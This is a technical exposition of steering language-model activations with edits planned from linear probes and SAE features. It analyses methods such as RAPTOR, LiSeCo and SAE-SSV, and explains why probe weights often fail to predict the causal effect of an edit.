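The normal range of a feature's activation has to be chosen. Xie and Al-Moubayed started from a feature's median activation when it is active, and tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median on three features and 200 examples. They kept the smallest multiple that changed the probability from a layer-11 probe by at least 0.02 on average and left fewer than a quarter of the probabilities below 0.02 or above 0.98. If the median for feature 1 in the example were 0.4, the planned increase of 1.98 would be almost five times the median, more than the largest multiple they tried.

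### Several concepts at once

A planner often wants to change one behaviour and leave others as they are. If each behaviour has a probe, each probe adds one linear constraint. Zhang and colleagues minimise the total absolute strength over all concept vectors, subject to a minimum probability for each concept they want to add and a maximum for each one they want to remove.

Such constraints can require larger edits when concepts overlap. Suppose two probes have unit-length weight vectors with a dot product of 0.5, and the plan has to raise the log-odds of concept A by 3. Adding 3 units of A's vector does so, but also raises the log-odds of concept B by 1.5. To keep B unchanged, the plan needs 4 units of A's vector and −2 units of B's. The total strength doubles from 3 to 6, and larger edits depend more on the assumption that the probes remain accurate.

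Zhang and colleagues used classifiers to score Llama-2-7B-chat's output for topic, formality and sentiment. As they increased the strength for sports, the text became more about sports, and formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable. With fixed vectors from an earlier method, topic hardly changed while the other two varied considerably. Solving for the strengths jointly therefore seems to help, at least for three largely unrelated concepts.

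### A plan for every layer

The plan described so far edits a single layer, but *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) fits a separate probe at each layer and edits every layer after the eighth. Ideally, these edits would be chosen together, because an edit in one layer changes the input of the next, but that problem has no closed-form solution. *LiSeCo* instead computes the shortest edit for each layer separately, which is again proportional to the probe's weights. It recalculates the edit as the model generates each token, and makes none if the probe's score is already within the permitted range.

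Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the edits on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. After the edits, the probes' scores fell within the requested range for every model and task, as the algebra requires. The researchers also varied the target from 0.01 to 0.99 and had external classifiers score the generated text. Lower targets produced fewer toxic or negative texts, so the formula ranked doses correctly, but it did not predict the size of their effects. The proportion of such texts did not equal the target, and some of both kinds remained even at the most extreme settings. The output covered the whole range from 0 to 1 only when switching from English to Spanish.

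Probe accuracy doesn't explain which tasks worked best. It reached about 90 per cent for toxicity and a little over 80 per cent for sentiment, but sentiment could be steered over a wider range.

### RAPTOR and what its success rate measures

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine Zhang and colleagues' strength formula with a more careful way of fitting the probe. They use logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and choose the penalty's strength, lambda, for each model, layer and concept based on accuracy on held-out examples.

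Before fitting, they rescale each activation coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one. Afterwards, they convert the fit back to raw units by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusting the intercept for the means. Without this conversion, the planned edits would be the wrong size. For example, if a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation is 2.5 per raw unit, so a planner who used 0.5 would compute an edit five times too large for that coordinate.

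The steering procedure goes through the layers in order. In three of the eight reported settings, it skips layers whose probe accuracy is below a threshold. At each remaining layer, it computes the probe's log-odds from the last token's activation. If they fall short of the target, it adds the weight vector, scaled to length one, at the strength given by the formula. The target probability is extreme, at 0.9999 when steering towards the concept and 0.0001 when steering away from it (log-odds of 9.21 and −9.21).

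The reported success rate is 1.000 in all eight settings. Gao and colleagues define this rate as the share of layer–prompt pairs in which the probe's own probability reaches the target after the edit. The edit strength t is calculated to make the probe reach exactly that target, so apart from rounding, any lower rate would point to a programming error. The success rate confirms that the code solves for t correctly but does not measure the language model's behaviour.

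The median edit strength was between 3.6 and 12.4 depending on the setting, but the largest was 249, and the largest values were mostly in late layers. One likely reason is that the formula divides by the length of w, so a probe with small weights produces a large edit. Choosing lambda by accuracy doesn't prevent this, because multiplying the weights and the intercept by the same positive number doesn't change any classification. The edits also adapted to the prompt less than one might expect. In six of the eight settings, the median strength in the hardest layer was the same as the maximum.

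Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target does not guarantee good output, and they tested the output separately. They generated continuations of 100 neutral film prompts with three random seeds each, and a language model rated the texts without being told which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR. A rival method of estimating the direction reached 2.14 with the same strength formula. RAPTOR's outputs scored 7.91 for quality.

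The probes gave near-certain probabilities, while the text's rating moved about one point on a ten-point scale. That is a real effect on behaviour, and better than the rival's, but much smaller than a target of 0.9999 suggests. The averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which the texts from every condition were valid, so they leave out cases where something went badly wrong. The rating for "overall steering success" is also hard to interpret, because the unsteered texts scored 5.61, against 6.05 for RAPTOR.

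In a run steered towards hate speech, the model wrote that understanding diverse perspectives makes society richer and more inclusive, even though the probes had reached their target in that setting too. This is a single example from the logs.

### Using classifiers only to choose the features

Another option is to use probe weights only to select the features, and to determine the edit by other means. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models.

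For every SAE feature, the method first compares how much the feature's average differs between two classes of text with how much it varies within each class. The 128 features with the highest ratios are the inputs to 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The method then averages the classifiers' weights, ranks the features by the size of their average weight, and keeps the smallest number that gives the best separation between the classes. These features define the subspace used for steering. The edit starts as the difference between the class means within this subspace and is then trained further.

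The training objective has three parts. One rewards an edited activation for being close to the mean of the target class, μ⁺, and far from the mean of the other, μ⁻. Another penalises damage to the model's predictions of text, and the last penalises the total absolute size of the edit. If z′ is the edited activation, the part concerning the means is

‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² = −2·z′·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) + constant

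The squared terms cancel, so this part is linear in the edit, like a probe's score, and longer edits along the mean difference always improve it. The penalty on damaged text and, to a lesser degree, the penalty on size limit the edit's strength. In effect, SAE-SSV sets the strength by a trade-off against the quality of the model's output instead of a target on the probe.

A separate language model judged whether the generated text showed the target attribute. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B the rates were as follows.

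| Version | Target attribute | Incoherent or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Without training the edit | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Without the penalty on damaged text | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

Selecting the right features was clearly not enough, since the untrained edit hardly changed the sentiment. But the comparison may confound the edit's direction with its strength. He and colleagues scale the initial edit to length one, while a trained sentiment vector has a length of about nine from its ten largest entries alone. Unless the strength used at generation time made up for this difference, the untrained edit was also much weaker. Testing the initial vector at nine times the strength would help show whether direction or strength explains its small effect.

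The full method did less well on new data, where the share of unusable outputs rose even though training had penalised damage to the text. On film reviews from another source, the success rate rose from 20.2 to 37.8 per cent and the share of unusable outputs from 16.7 to 28.7 per cent. When the goal was to make the model answer questions falsely, success rose from 32.4 to 48.9 per cent and unusable outputs from 9.8 to 41.3 per cent.

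### The comparison with algorithmic recourse

Planning changes from a linear classifier is an older problem in research on algorithmic recourse, which studies what people can do to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) presents a method for finding the smallest changes that would make a linear classifier approve an applicant. The method excludes impossible changes, such as making an applicant younger. It measures the size of a change in population percentiles, for much the same reason that a planner might measure feature changes in standard deviations. It can also show that no allowed change would get an applicant approved, as with the unreachable targets above.

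Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that aiming for the nearest approved profile may not be the easiest way for an applicant to gain approval. A counterfactual explanation gives feature values that would have led to approval, but changing one feature can change others. For example, a higher salary tends to raise savings. An applicant who treats the two as independent may plan to increase both when a smaller rise in salary would be enough. Finding the action that takes the least effort therefore requires a causal model of the features.

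SAE features can influence each other in this way if they come from different layers. Suppose that feature 1 in the example belongs to an earlier layer, and each unit added to it raises feature 2 by 0.5. Its total effect on the score is then 1.5 + 0.5·0.5 = 1.75 per unit, so increasing feature 1 alone by 1.88 reaches the target, compared with 2.20 if it did not affect feature 2. Adding both amounts in the plan (1.98, 0.66) would overshoot the target, giving a predicted probability of 0.94.

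Steering differs from lending because a lending classifier makes the decision, so changing its output is success by definition. A steering surrogate doesn't determine what the language model does, so even a planner with a perfect causal model of how features influence each other would still have to check whether the language model's behaviour follows the surrogate's score.

### The premises of a plan

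For a plan's predicted gain to appear in the model's output, five premises have to hold.

1. The weights equal the causal slopes, so that w_i = s_i for every feature in the plan. Guo and colleagues compared probe weights with the first-order effect of a one-unit steering edit, which they computed from gradients and call the intervention attribution. For features picked by one of their selection methods, the attribution was only a few per cent of the weight. When they gave the probe additional inputs, the sign of the weight reversed in 108 of 361 cases, though the attribution of the edit had not changed. A plan based on the original weights and one based on the new weights would push those features in opposite directions.

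2. The intercept still holds after the edit. The edit must not disturb the influences that the intercept absorbs, and the text must resemble the data used for fitting. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's test of switching Gemma from English to Spanish, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.91 on familiar kinds of text, 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. Llama's only fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Such failures could come from the weights as well as the intercept.

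3. The effects of the edits add up. The surrogate predicts a gain of w_1·Δ_1 + w_2·Δ_2, with no allowance for one edit strengthening or weakening another. A plan that changes only feature 1 does not need this premise, while the shortest edit does.

4. The slopes stay constant over the whole range of the edit. Concentrating the change in one feature makes this premise more demanding, since that feature has to move further: 2.20 units in the example instead of 1.98. RAPTOR's strength of 249 relies on the same slope from the first unit to the last.

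5. The edit has no costly side effects. The length of an edit is a convenient stand-in for the harm it does, but two edits of equal length can damage the output to very different degrees. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered Gemma towards Spanish on unfamiliar text, it often wrote in French or Portuguese instead.

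## Why observed activations do not determine the effect of an edit

An edit plan assumes that each probe weight equals the causal slope of its feature. But activations and scores from unedited runs can be compatible with many different effects of the same edit, as Guo and colleagues prove for a broad class of responses. More prompts or better labels therefore do not guarantee that the assumption holds. Guo and colleagues also split the difference between a probe's prediction and an edit's first-order effect into three errors.

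### The effect of an edit and its first-order part

Let H stand for the model's activations at the chosen layer, at every token position after the first, and let F(H) be the behaviour score that the remaining layers compute from them. An edit adds a vector Δ(H), which may differ from prompt to prompt. Its finite effect is the average change in the score:

finite effect = average over prompts of F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)

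Measuring this requires running the model again for every edit. For small edits there is a cheaper approximation based on the gradient ∇F(H), the list of slopes of the score with respect to each coordinate of H. Multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over prompts gives the intervention attribution:

α = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇F(H)

If the edit adds t·d_i on every prompt, then α/t equals d_i·γ, where γ is the average gradient. For small edits, this is the causal sensitivity s_i, which a planner hopes w_i will match.

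The linear approximation gets worse as edits get larger. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses this error for patching, an edit that substitutes activations from another run. The error consists of a term for the curvature of the score along the edit, which is usually larger, and a cubic remainder. Doubling the size of an edit doubles its first-order effect but quadruples the curvature term.

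A feature has no single sensitivity, because the effect of an edit depends on its type and position. Suppose that on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" a feature has an activation of 4 at "Turkey" and is inactive at the last token. Suppose also that steering raises the score by 0.1 per unit of d_i added at "Turkey" and by 0.02 per unit added at the last token. To first order, zero-ablating the feature then lowers the score by 0.4, because it removes 4 units at "Turkey". *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that patching results also depend on the output metric and on how the experimenter defines the component to be patched.

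The set of prompts matters because α is an average. If a feature raises the score by 0.3 per unit on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the rest, its average sensitivity is zero, although steering changes the score on every prompt. Guo and colleagues therefore compute everything within strata, which are groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens. When they pooled the strata of a task, differences between strata made up a median of 63 to 82 per cent of a probe weight, depending on the model. Such a weight mostly reflects differences in answer or prompt length.

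### Two responses that agree on every observed activation

The argument starts from three assumptions that favor the probe. An edit affects the score only by changing H, so the edited score is F(H + Δ(H)). The probe's target is the score itself, apart from rescaling and random noise. F is smooth, so it has a gradient everywhere.

The other two premises are more open to challenge. The first is that the planner cannot rule out responses that differ from F by an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The second is that the average edit lies at least partly outside V, the span of the differences between observed activations.

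Under these premises, the observed data are compatible with every possible value of α, positive or negative. To see why, choose a vector ζ at right angles to V and one observed activation x_0, and define a second response:

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x_0)

For any observed activation x, the difference x − x_0 lies in V, so the added term is zero. F and F′ therefore give the same score on every prompt. Their gradients differ by ζ everywhere, which changes the attribution by the average edit times ζ. Rescaling ζ can make this change arbitrarily large in either direction. The finite effect changes by the same amount, so the problem doesn't come from the first-order approximation.

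With two features, the score can be pictured as the height of a flat sheet above a table top whose two coordinates are the features' activations. If the two activations are equal on every prompt, all the prompts lie on one diagonal line, and the data determine the sheet's height only above that line. The sheet can tilt about the line without changing its height above any prompt. Raising both activations by the same amount moves along the line, so the data determine how the score changes. Raising only one moves off the line, where the change in score depends on the tilt, which the data do not determine.

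For example, suppose three prompts have activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) and scores 0, 1 and 2. The score could be x_2, x_1, 5x_1 − 4x_2 or 4x_2 − 3x_1. All four fit the data perfectly, but adding one unit of feature 1 changes the score by 0, 1, 5 and −3 respectively. Any statistic computed from these prompts is the same in all four cases, including correlations, differences between class means, rank tests and the weights of any probe. Replacing the linear surrogate with a neural network wouldn't determine which effect is correct, since it would be trained on the same three prompts.

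*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses the same idea to show how a bank could hide discrimination. The bank's loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income, as a third input, and adds 1,000·(0.4·income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look unimportant. A language model's slopes outside V result from training rather than a deliberate choice like the bank's, but they too cannot be determined from behaviour on real data.

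The result of Anders and colleagues also applies to data on a curved surface, where the span can be misleading. Suppose the activations lie evenly along the upper half of a circle of radius 1. Differences between these points span the whole plane, so adding a nonzero affine function to F would change some of the scores. Adding k·(x_1² + x_2² − 1) would change none of them, because it is zero everywhere on the circle, but it would change the average upward slope by about 1.27k. If the planner cannot rule out curved alternatives like this one, the data may not determine the effect of an edit, even when differences between activations span the whole space.

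It therefore matters how many alternatives the planner can rule out. Guo and colleagues point out that limiting how quickly the gradient changes does not help, because the gradients of F and F′ differ by a constant. Limiting the size of the gradient would exclude very steep tilts and so confine α to an interval. That interval will usually include both positive and negative values unless the edit has a large effect within V.

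### How often edits leave the observed data

In the evaluation by Guo and colleagues, the median share of a steering edit's length that lay outside the observed span was about 99.95 per cent in each of their four models. The design makes such a high figure almost inevitable, because no stratum had more than eleven prompts, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions. The final position alone has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Even a random direction would have about 99.3 per cent of its length outside a ten-dimensional span in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The figure confirms that the proposition applies to their strata, but it isn't evidence that activations from natural text do not vary in those directions. The researchers say that a small observed span does not imply a small span in the population.

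A planner with many thousands of varied prompts might have data that span the whole space, but the probe's weights could still be imprecise. If two features almost always move together, their difference varies very little, and fitting the probe means estimating their separate slopes from that small variation. If the standard deviation of the difference is 100 times smaller, the same precision requires about 10,000 times as many prompts, other things being equal.

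Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that edits produce unusual activations in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their geometric example, natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and combining the first coordinate of one natural point with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41r from the centre. They also compared natural activations with the results of three common methods: shifting activations by a mean difference, replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between prompts. For each method, the difference between altered and natural activations was larger than the difference between two sets of natural activations.

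This differs slightly from the situation in the proposition because the point outside the disc is still in the same plane, so it is outside the distribution but inside the span. A linear response would be predictable there, but a curved one might not be. An unusual activation can also be harmless. Grant and colleagues distinguish changes that later layers cancel from changes that activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. Only the second kind can make an intervention misleading about the model's normal behaviour.

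*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a network could contain such a pathway. It considers two directions inside a layer. One varies a great deal between prompts, but the layer's output matrix cancels it. The other, called dormant, hardly varies between prompts but would affect the output if it did. Suppose two prompts differ by 2 along the cancelled direction and not at all along the dormant one. Patching the direction halfway between them, by copying the activation's component along it from one prompt to the other, moves the activation by 1 along each of the original directions. The dormant direction can now influence the output. A probe fitted to natural prompts has almost no data on that influence.

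Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different steering vectors have the same effect, because adding any direction to which the output doesn't respond leaves the effect unchanged. If they are right, a known behaviour doesn't determine which vector produced it. When they steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality, adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector changed the classifier scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

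The experiment is weak evidence that leaving the observed span is often harmless, as it should be if models barely respond to most directions. The random vectors had length one, while the steering vectors were unscaled differences between activations, so the random vectors may have been tiny by comparison. In one comparison, two vectors more than 120 degrees apart gave similar scores, which could also mean that neither steered the model much. Also, decoder directions are not random, because an SAE learns them from directions in which activations vary.

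### Three sources of disagreement

The proposition says that a probe's prediction can be wrong, but not by how much or why. For that one needs the gradients. Guo and colleagues compare α with the probe-implied change ρ, which is the probe's weight times the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. Their formula uses four vectors:

- u is the average edit.
- γ is the average gradient.
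- β is the slope from a least-squares regression of the score on all the coordinates of H. If there are too few prompts to determine β, any solution will do.
- q is the average movement of the whole activation, in the unedited data, when the probe's input changes by as much as u changes it. It is the activation pattern, scaled to the size of the edit.

The probe's prediction ρ equals q·β, the change in the score that the regression associates with everything moving as it usually does. The attribution is the average of a product, so it equals the product of the averages plus a covariance:

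α = u·γ + cov(edit, gradient)

Subtracting α from ρ, and both adding and subtracting q·γ, gives

ρ − α = q·(β − γ) + (q − u)·γ − cov(edit, gradient)

Guo and colleagues call q·(β − γ) the Stein residual, (q − u)·γ the omitted-variable term, and the covariance the edit-gradient covariance. The identity holds for any linear least-squares probe and any set of prompts, as long as the averages are finite and the probe's inputs are not redundant. An experiment can't refute the identity but can measure each term. The terms can cancel, so a small gap does not imply that all three are small.

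The stated result covers probes on linear readings of the activation, such as its projection onto a decoder direction. An SAE's encoder is not linear, but the algebra also works for a surrogate fitted to the feature activations z_i if we treat those activations and the SAE's error term together as the coordinates of H. The gradient with respect to z_i is then d_i·∇F.

#### Curved responses

Suppose a single activation x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the score is x³. The scores are −1 and 1, so the fitted slope is 1. But the derivative of x³ is 3x², which is 3 at both points. For an edit that adds one unit to x, the fitted slope gives ρ = 1 and the derivative gives α = 3. The Stein residual accounts for the entire difference, ρ − α = −2.

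The probe can also overestimate the effect of an edit. If the score is tanh(3x), an S-shaped curve, it rises steeply around zero and is almost flat at the observed activations, −1 and 1. The fitted slope is 0.995, but the average gradient is 0.03, so a small edit has about 3 per cent of the effect that the probe predicts. Guo and colleagues report median gaps of similar size, although other terms also contribute to the gaps in their data.

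In these cases, the fitted slope describes the change from one group of prompts to the other. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) discusses a related result that economists use: with suitable controls, a regression slope is a weighted average of the slopes of a curved response. For x³, the fitted slope is the average of 3x² over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which is 1. But a planner who makes small edits needs the slopes at the prompts themselves.

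#### Features that move together

In the table-top example, the activations have the form H = (X, X). If the score is x_2, the probe uses only x_1, and the edit raises only x_1 by one, then ρ = 1 and α = 0, as in the earlier example of a probe on the wrong coordinate. Whenever x_1 rises by one in the data, x_2 does too, so q = (1, 1). The edit is u = (1, 0) and the gradient is γ = (0, 1). The omitted-variable term is therefore γ·(q − u) = (0, 1)·(0, 1) = 1, which accounts for the whole gap between ρ and α.

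Changing the response while keeping the data the same shows how this term is connected to the proposition.

| True score | Probe-implied change ρ | Attribution α | Omitted-variable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5x_1 − 4x_2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 4x_2 − 3x_1 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The probe is correct in the second row by luck, since nothing in the data distinguishes that row from the others. Adding x_2 to the probe wouldn't help, because the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all fit equally well.

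A larger probe does help when features are correlated but not identical. If it uses every coordinate of H, and no coordinate is an exact combination of the others, then q = u and the omitted-variable term disappears. But a prompt with five positions after the first has 17,920 coordinates in Gemma-2-9B, so the regression would need more than 17,920 prompts, all of the same length. SAEs also sometimes split one concept into several features whose activations depend on each other, which adds another difficulty.

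The omitted variable can also be the same feature at a different position. In "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zero-ablating the feature lowered the score by 0.4. A probe that uses only the last token, where the feature never fires, predicts no change because its input is the same before and after the edit. Thus ρ = 0 whatever the probe's weight, and its error equals the entire attribution. The omitted-variable term accounts for all of this error if the activation and the slope at "Turkey" are the same on every prompt, but part of the error belongs to the edit-gradient covariance if they vary together. Many surrogates use the last token because that is where the model produces its answer, but features for the subject of a sentence often fire earlier. Averaging the probe's input over positions makes the input change with such edits, though the weights can still be wrong for other reasons.

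#### Edits whose size varies

Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance between the edit and the gradient is zero. Zero-ablation removes whatever activation is present, so the size of the edit varies with the prompt. This covariance can then be nonzero, because the model may be more sensitive to a feature on prompts where that feature is strongly active.

Suppose that x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and that the score is x²/4. The gradient is x/2, so it is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. Zero-ablation changes x by 0 on the first half and by −2 on the second. The products of gradient and edit are therefore 0 and −2, and their average is α = −1. The probe estimate is the average edit, −1, times the fitted slope, ½, so ρ = −½. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term are both zero here, so the gap α − ρ = −½ comes entirely from the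 covariance between gradient and edit.

In this example, the probe predicts the effect of ablation better than the attribution does. Ablation lowers the score from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, an average change of −½, exactly as the probe predicts. The fitted line gives the correct change because the edit moves each prompt to x = 0, where the data already include the score. The attribution overestimates the change because the gradient at x = 2 is steeper than the average slope between x = 2 and x = 0. Adding the curvature term from *When Attribution Patching Lies* would correct the attribution exactly, since the score is quadratic. A gap between ρ and α therefore indicates a probe error only when α is close to the real effect. Guo and colleagues check whether α is close separately, by running the edited model.

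The probe does worse with mean-ablation. Setting x to its average of 1 adds one unit on half the prompts and subtracts one on the rest. The average edit is zero, so a linear probe must predict no average effect. The attribution is −½, and the real change is −¼.

The covariance can be especially large for rare features. For an ablation at one position, its size relative to u·γ is the product of three numbers: the absolute correlation between the activation and the slope, the activation's standard deviation divided by its mean, and the same ratio for the slope. If a feature is active on one prompt in a hundred, always with the same activation, its standard deviation is almost ten times its mean. If the slope's standard deviation equals its mean, a correlation of 0.2 then makes the covariance twice as large as u·γ. If the covariance and u·γ have opposite signs, the covariance reverses the direction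 of the predicted effect. For a feature that is active on half the prompts, with the same correlation and slope variation, the covariance would be a fifth of u·γ.

### What would make the weights correct

Each of the three terms vanishes under different conditions, and no single condition removes all of them.

| Condition | Stein residual | Omitted-variable term | Edit-gradient covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
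| The response is affine | Zero | Can remain | Zero |
| The activations are Gaussian, with no redundant coordinates | Zero | Can remain | Can remain |
| The probe uses every coordinate, and none is redundant | Can remain | Zero | Can remain |
| The edit is the same on every prompt | Can remain | Can remain | Zero |

An affine response has the same gradient everywhere, so curvature and varying sensitivity cannot cause errors in the probe's estimate, but features that vary together still can. Every response in the example with H = (X, X) is affine, yet the data do not determine the effect of an edit.

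The Gaussian case is more surprising because the response can be curved. When the activations are Gaussian, the covariance between H and F(H) equals the covariance matrix of H times the average gradient of F, a result known as Stein's lemma. Least squares multiplies the covariance between H and F(H) by the inverse of that matrix, so its weights equal the average gradient. For example, if x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the regression slope of x³ on x is 3, which is also the average of its gradient, 3x². The same curve gave a slope of 1 when the activations were only −1 and 1.

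A least-squares probe gives the correct average sensitivity for steering if the activations are Gaussian and the probe uses all of their coordinates. SAE features are far from Gaussian, since they are never negative and are zero on most tokens. A small sample of prompts is not Gaussian either, even if the population is. Even a correct average can be wrong for an individual prompt, which matters to a planner who computes a separate edit strength for each one.

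### What gradients and edited runs add

The proposition limits what anyone can learn from a table of activations and scores alone. Someone who has the model can also compute gradients, which include the slopes in directions where the observed activations don't vary. In the example with H = (X, X), the gradient would be (0, 1) or (5, −4), which distinguishes the possible responses. Running the model with one unit added to x_1 would also distinguish them.

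A probe needs only stored activations and scores, but these lack the information that determines the effect of an edit. A fitting method may still return a single answer, for instance by penalizing large weights, but the penalty is an assumption about the model rather than something learned from the data. Gradients supply some of the missing information, which weakens the case for using a probe as a surrogate. However, they describe the model's response only at the prompts where they are computed and provide little information about distant activations.

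### Logistic probes

The proposition also applies to logistic probes, because F and F′ produce the same data whichever probe one fits. The decomposition does not apply to them, because it relies on the equations that least squares solves, and logistic regression solves different ones. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) notes that the bias from omitted variables in linear regression has a well-known expression, but that its authors knew of none for yes-or-no outcomes.

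The difference can be large even when the features are independent. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are x_1 + 3x_2, and each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Raising x_1 by one unit always adds 1 to the log-odds. A least-squares probe that predicts the log-odds from x_1 alone has the correct weight of 1, and all three terms of the decomposition are zero for this probe because the response is linear in log-odds, the features are uncorrelated and the edit is constant. A logistic probe that predicts the yes-or-no answers from x_1 alone has a weight of only 0.20, a fifth of the causal sensitivity, because "yes" makes up 55 per cent of the answers when x_1 is 1 and 45 per cent when it is −1.

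## How the fitting method changes the weights

Two probes can predict a score almost equally well and still have very different weights. When features overlap or barely vary, the training data constrain the weights only weakly, and the regularization penalty largely determines them. The probe's sensitivity to a feature therefore depends partly on the fitting method.

Suppose a logistic probe has 100 training examples and a single feature, which is 1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one. Any positive weight classifies all of them correctly. Without a penalty there is no best weight, because a larger one always fits slightly better. With a ridge penalty of (lambda/2)·w², the weight is 3.4 for lambda = 1, 7.2 for lambda = 0.01 and 11.4 for lambda = 0.0001. All three probes have perfect accuracy and a perfect AUROC, but for the same change in log-odds, the probe with lambda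 = 1 implies an edit more than three times as large as the probe with lambda = 0.0001. RAPTOR chooses lambda by accuracy on held-out examples, which could not distinguish these probes. Perfect separation is common, since a probe with more weights than training examples can nearly always achieve it.

### Ridge and least-squares weights

Least squares minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. Ridge regression adds lambda times the sum of squared weights. The difference is easiest to see along the principal directions of the activations, which are perpendicular axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. Measured along these axes, as Emneby and colleagues show, the fit splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let x_j be the activation of example j along one direction and f_j its target, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w for that direction minimises

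sum of (w·x_j − f_j)² + lambda·w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (sum of x_j·f_j) / (sum of x_j² + lambda). Dividing top and bottom by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (variance + lambda/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the target. Least squares is the case lambda = 0.

Least squares can give large weights to directions that are unrelated to the target. In a finite sample, the covariance between such a direction and the target is rarely exactly zero. It is typically about σ_x·σ_f/√n, where σ_x and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activation along that direction and of the target, and n is the number of prompts. Least squares divides this covariance by σ_x², so the weight is typically about σ_f/(σ_x·√n), which grows without limit as σ_x approaches zero. The table gives an invented example with 8,000 prompts, a target with a standard deviation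 of 1, and lambda = 10,000, so lambda/n = 1.25.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, related to the target | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| B, unrelated to it | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Least squares gives the unrelated direction, B, more than four times the weight of the related direction, A. This hardly affects the predictions because B varies so little. Its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.011, compared with 0.5 for A. But a steering vector made from these weights points mostly along B. Ridge removes B almost entirely because the divisor can't fall below 1.25.

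Ridge also shrinks the useful weight from 0.25 to 0.19. An edit along A whose strength is calculated from the ridge weight would be 31 per cent larger than one calculated from the least-squares weight. The penalty can therefore improve the direction of an edit while making its size less accurate.

As lambda grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets no weight, however much it varies. But the formula does not account for the network's later layers. Emneby and colleagues prove only that least squares is prone to put weight on low-variance, irrelevant directions. They had to test whether ridge finds directions the network uses.

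### Comparison with a direction trained on interventions

Their reference is Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that trains a direction on the results of interventions. It takes a base prompt and a source prompt, and replaces the base activation's component along a unit direction v with the source's component:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

The rest of the model then runs on h′. Gradient descent adjusts v until the output is as close as possible to the correct output for the source.

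The first test uses a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained to predict the symbols emitted by a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are called the belief state. Emneby and colleagues can calculate the exact belief state for every sequence and the correct next-symbol probabilities for every belief state, so they know what a correct edit would do. They fitted probes for the belief state to all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling noise. Then they made the smallest edit that changed the probe's output by the desired amount.

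For the second test, they probed Llama-2-7B for birth years, using 8,000 prompts and the layer 8 activation at the last token of the person's name. They swapped the component along each direction between people and checked whether the model's expected decade moved to that of the person the component came from. In both tests, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's output after the edit and the correct output.

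| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

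The least-squares probe predicts best in both models but barely changes the output of either. On Llama, its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no edit. Ridge achieves about nine tenths of DAS's improvement. Its control is still partial, since its loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 for no edit and 2.5 for DAS.

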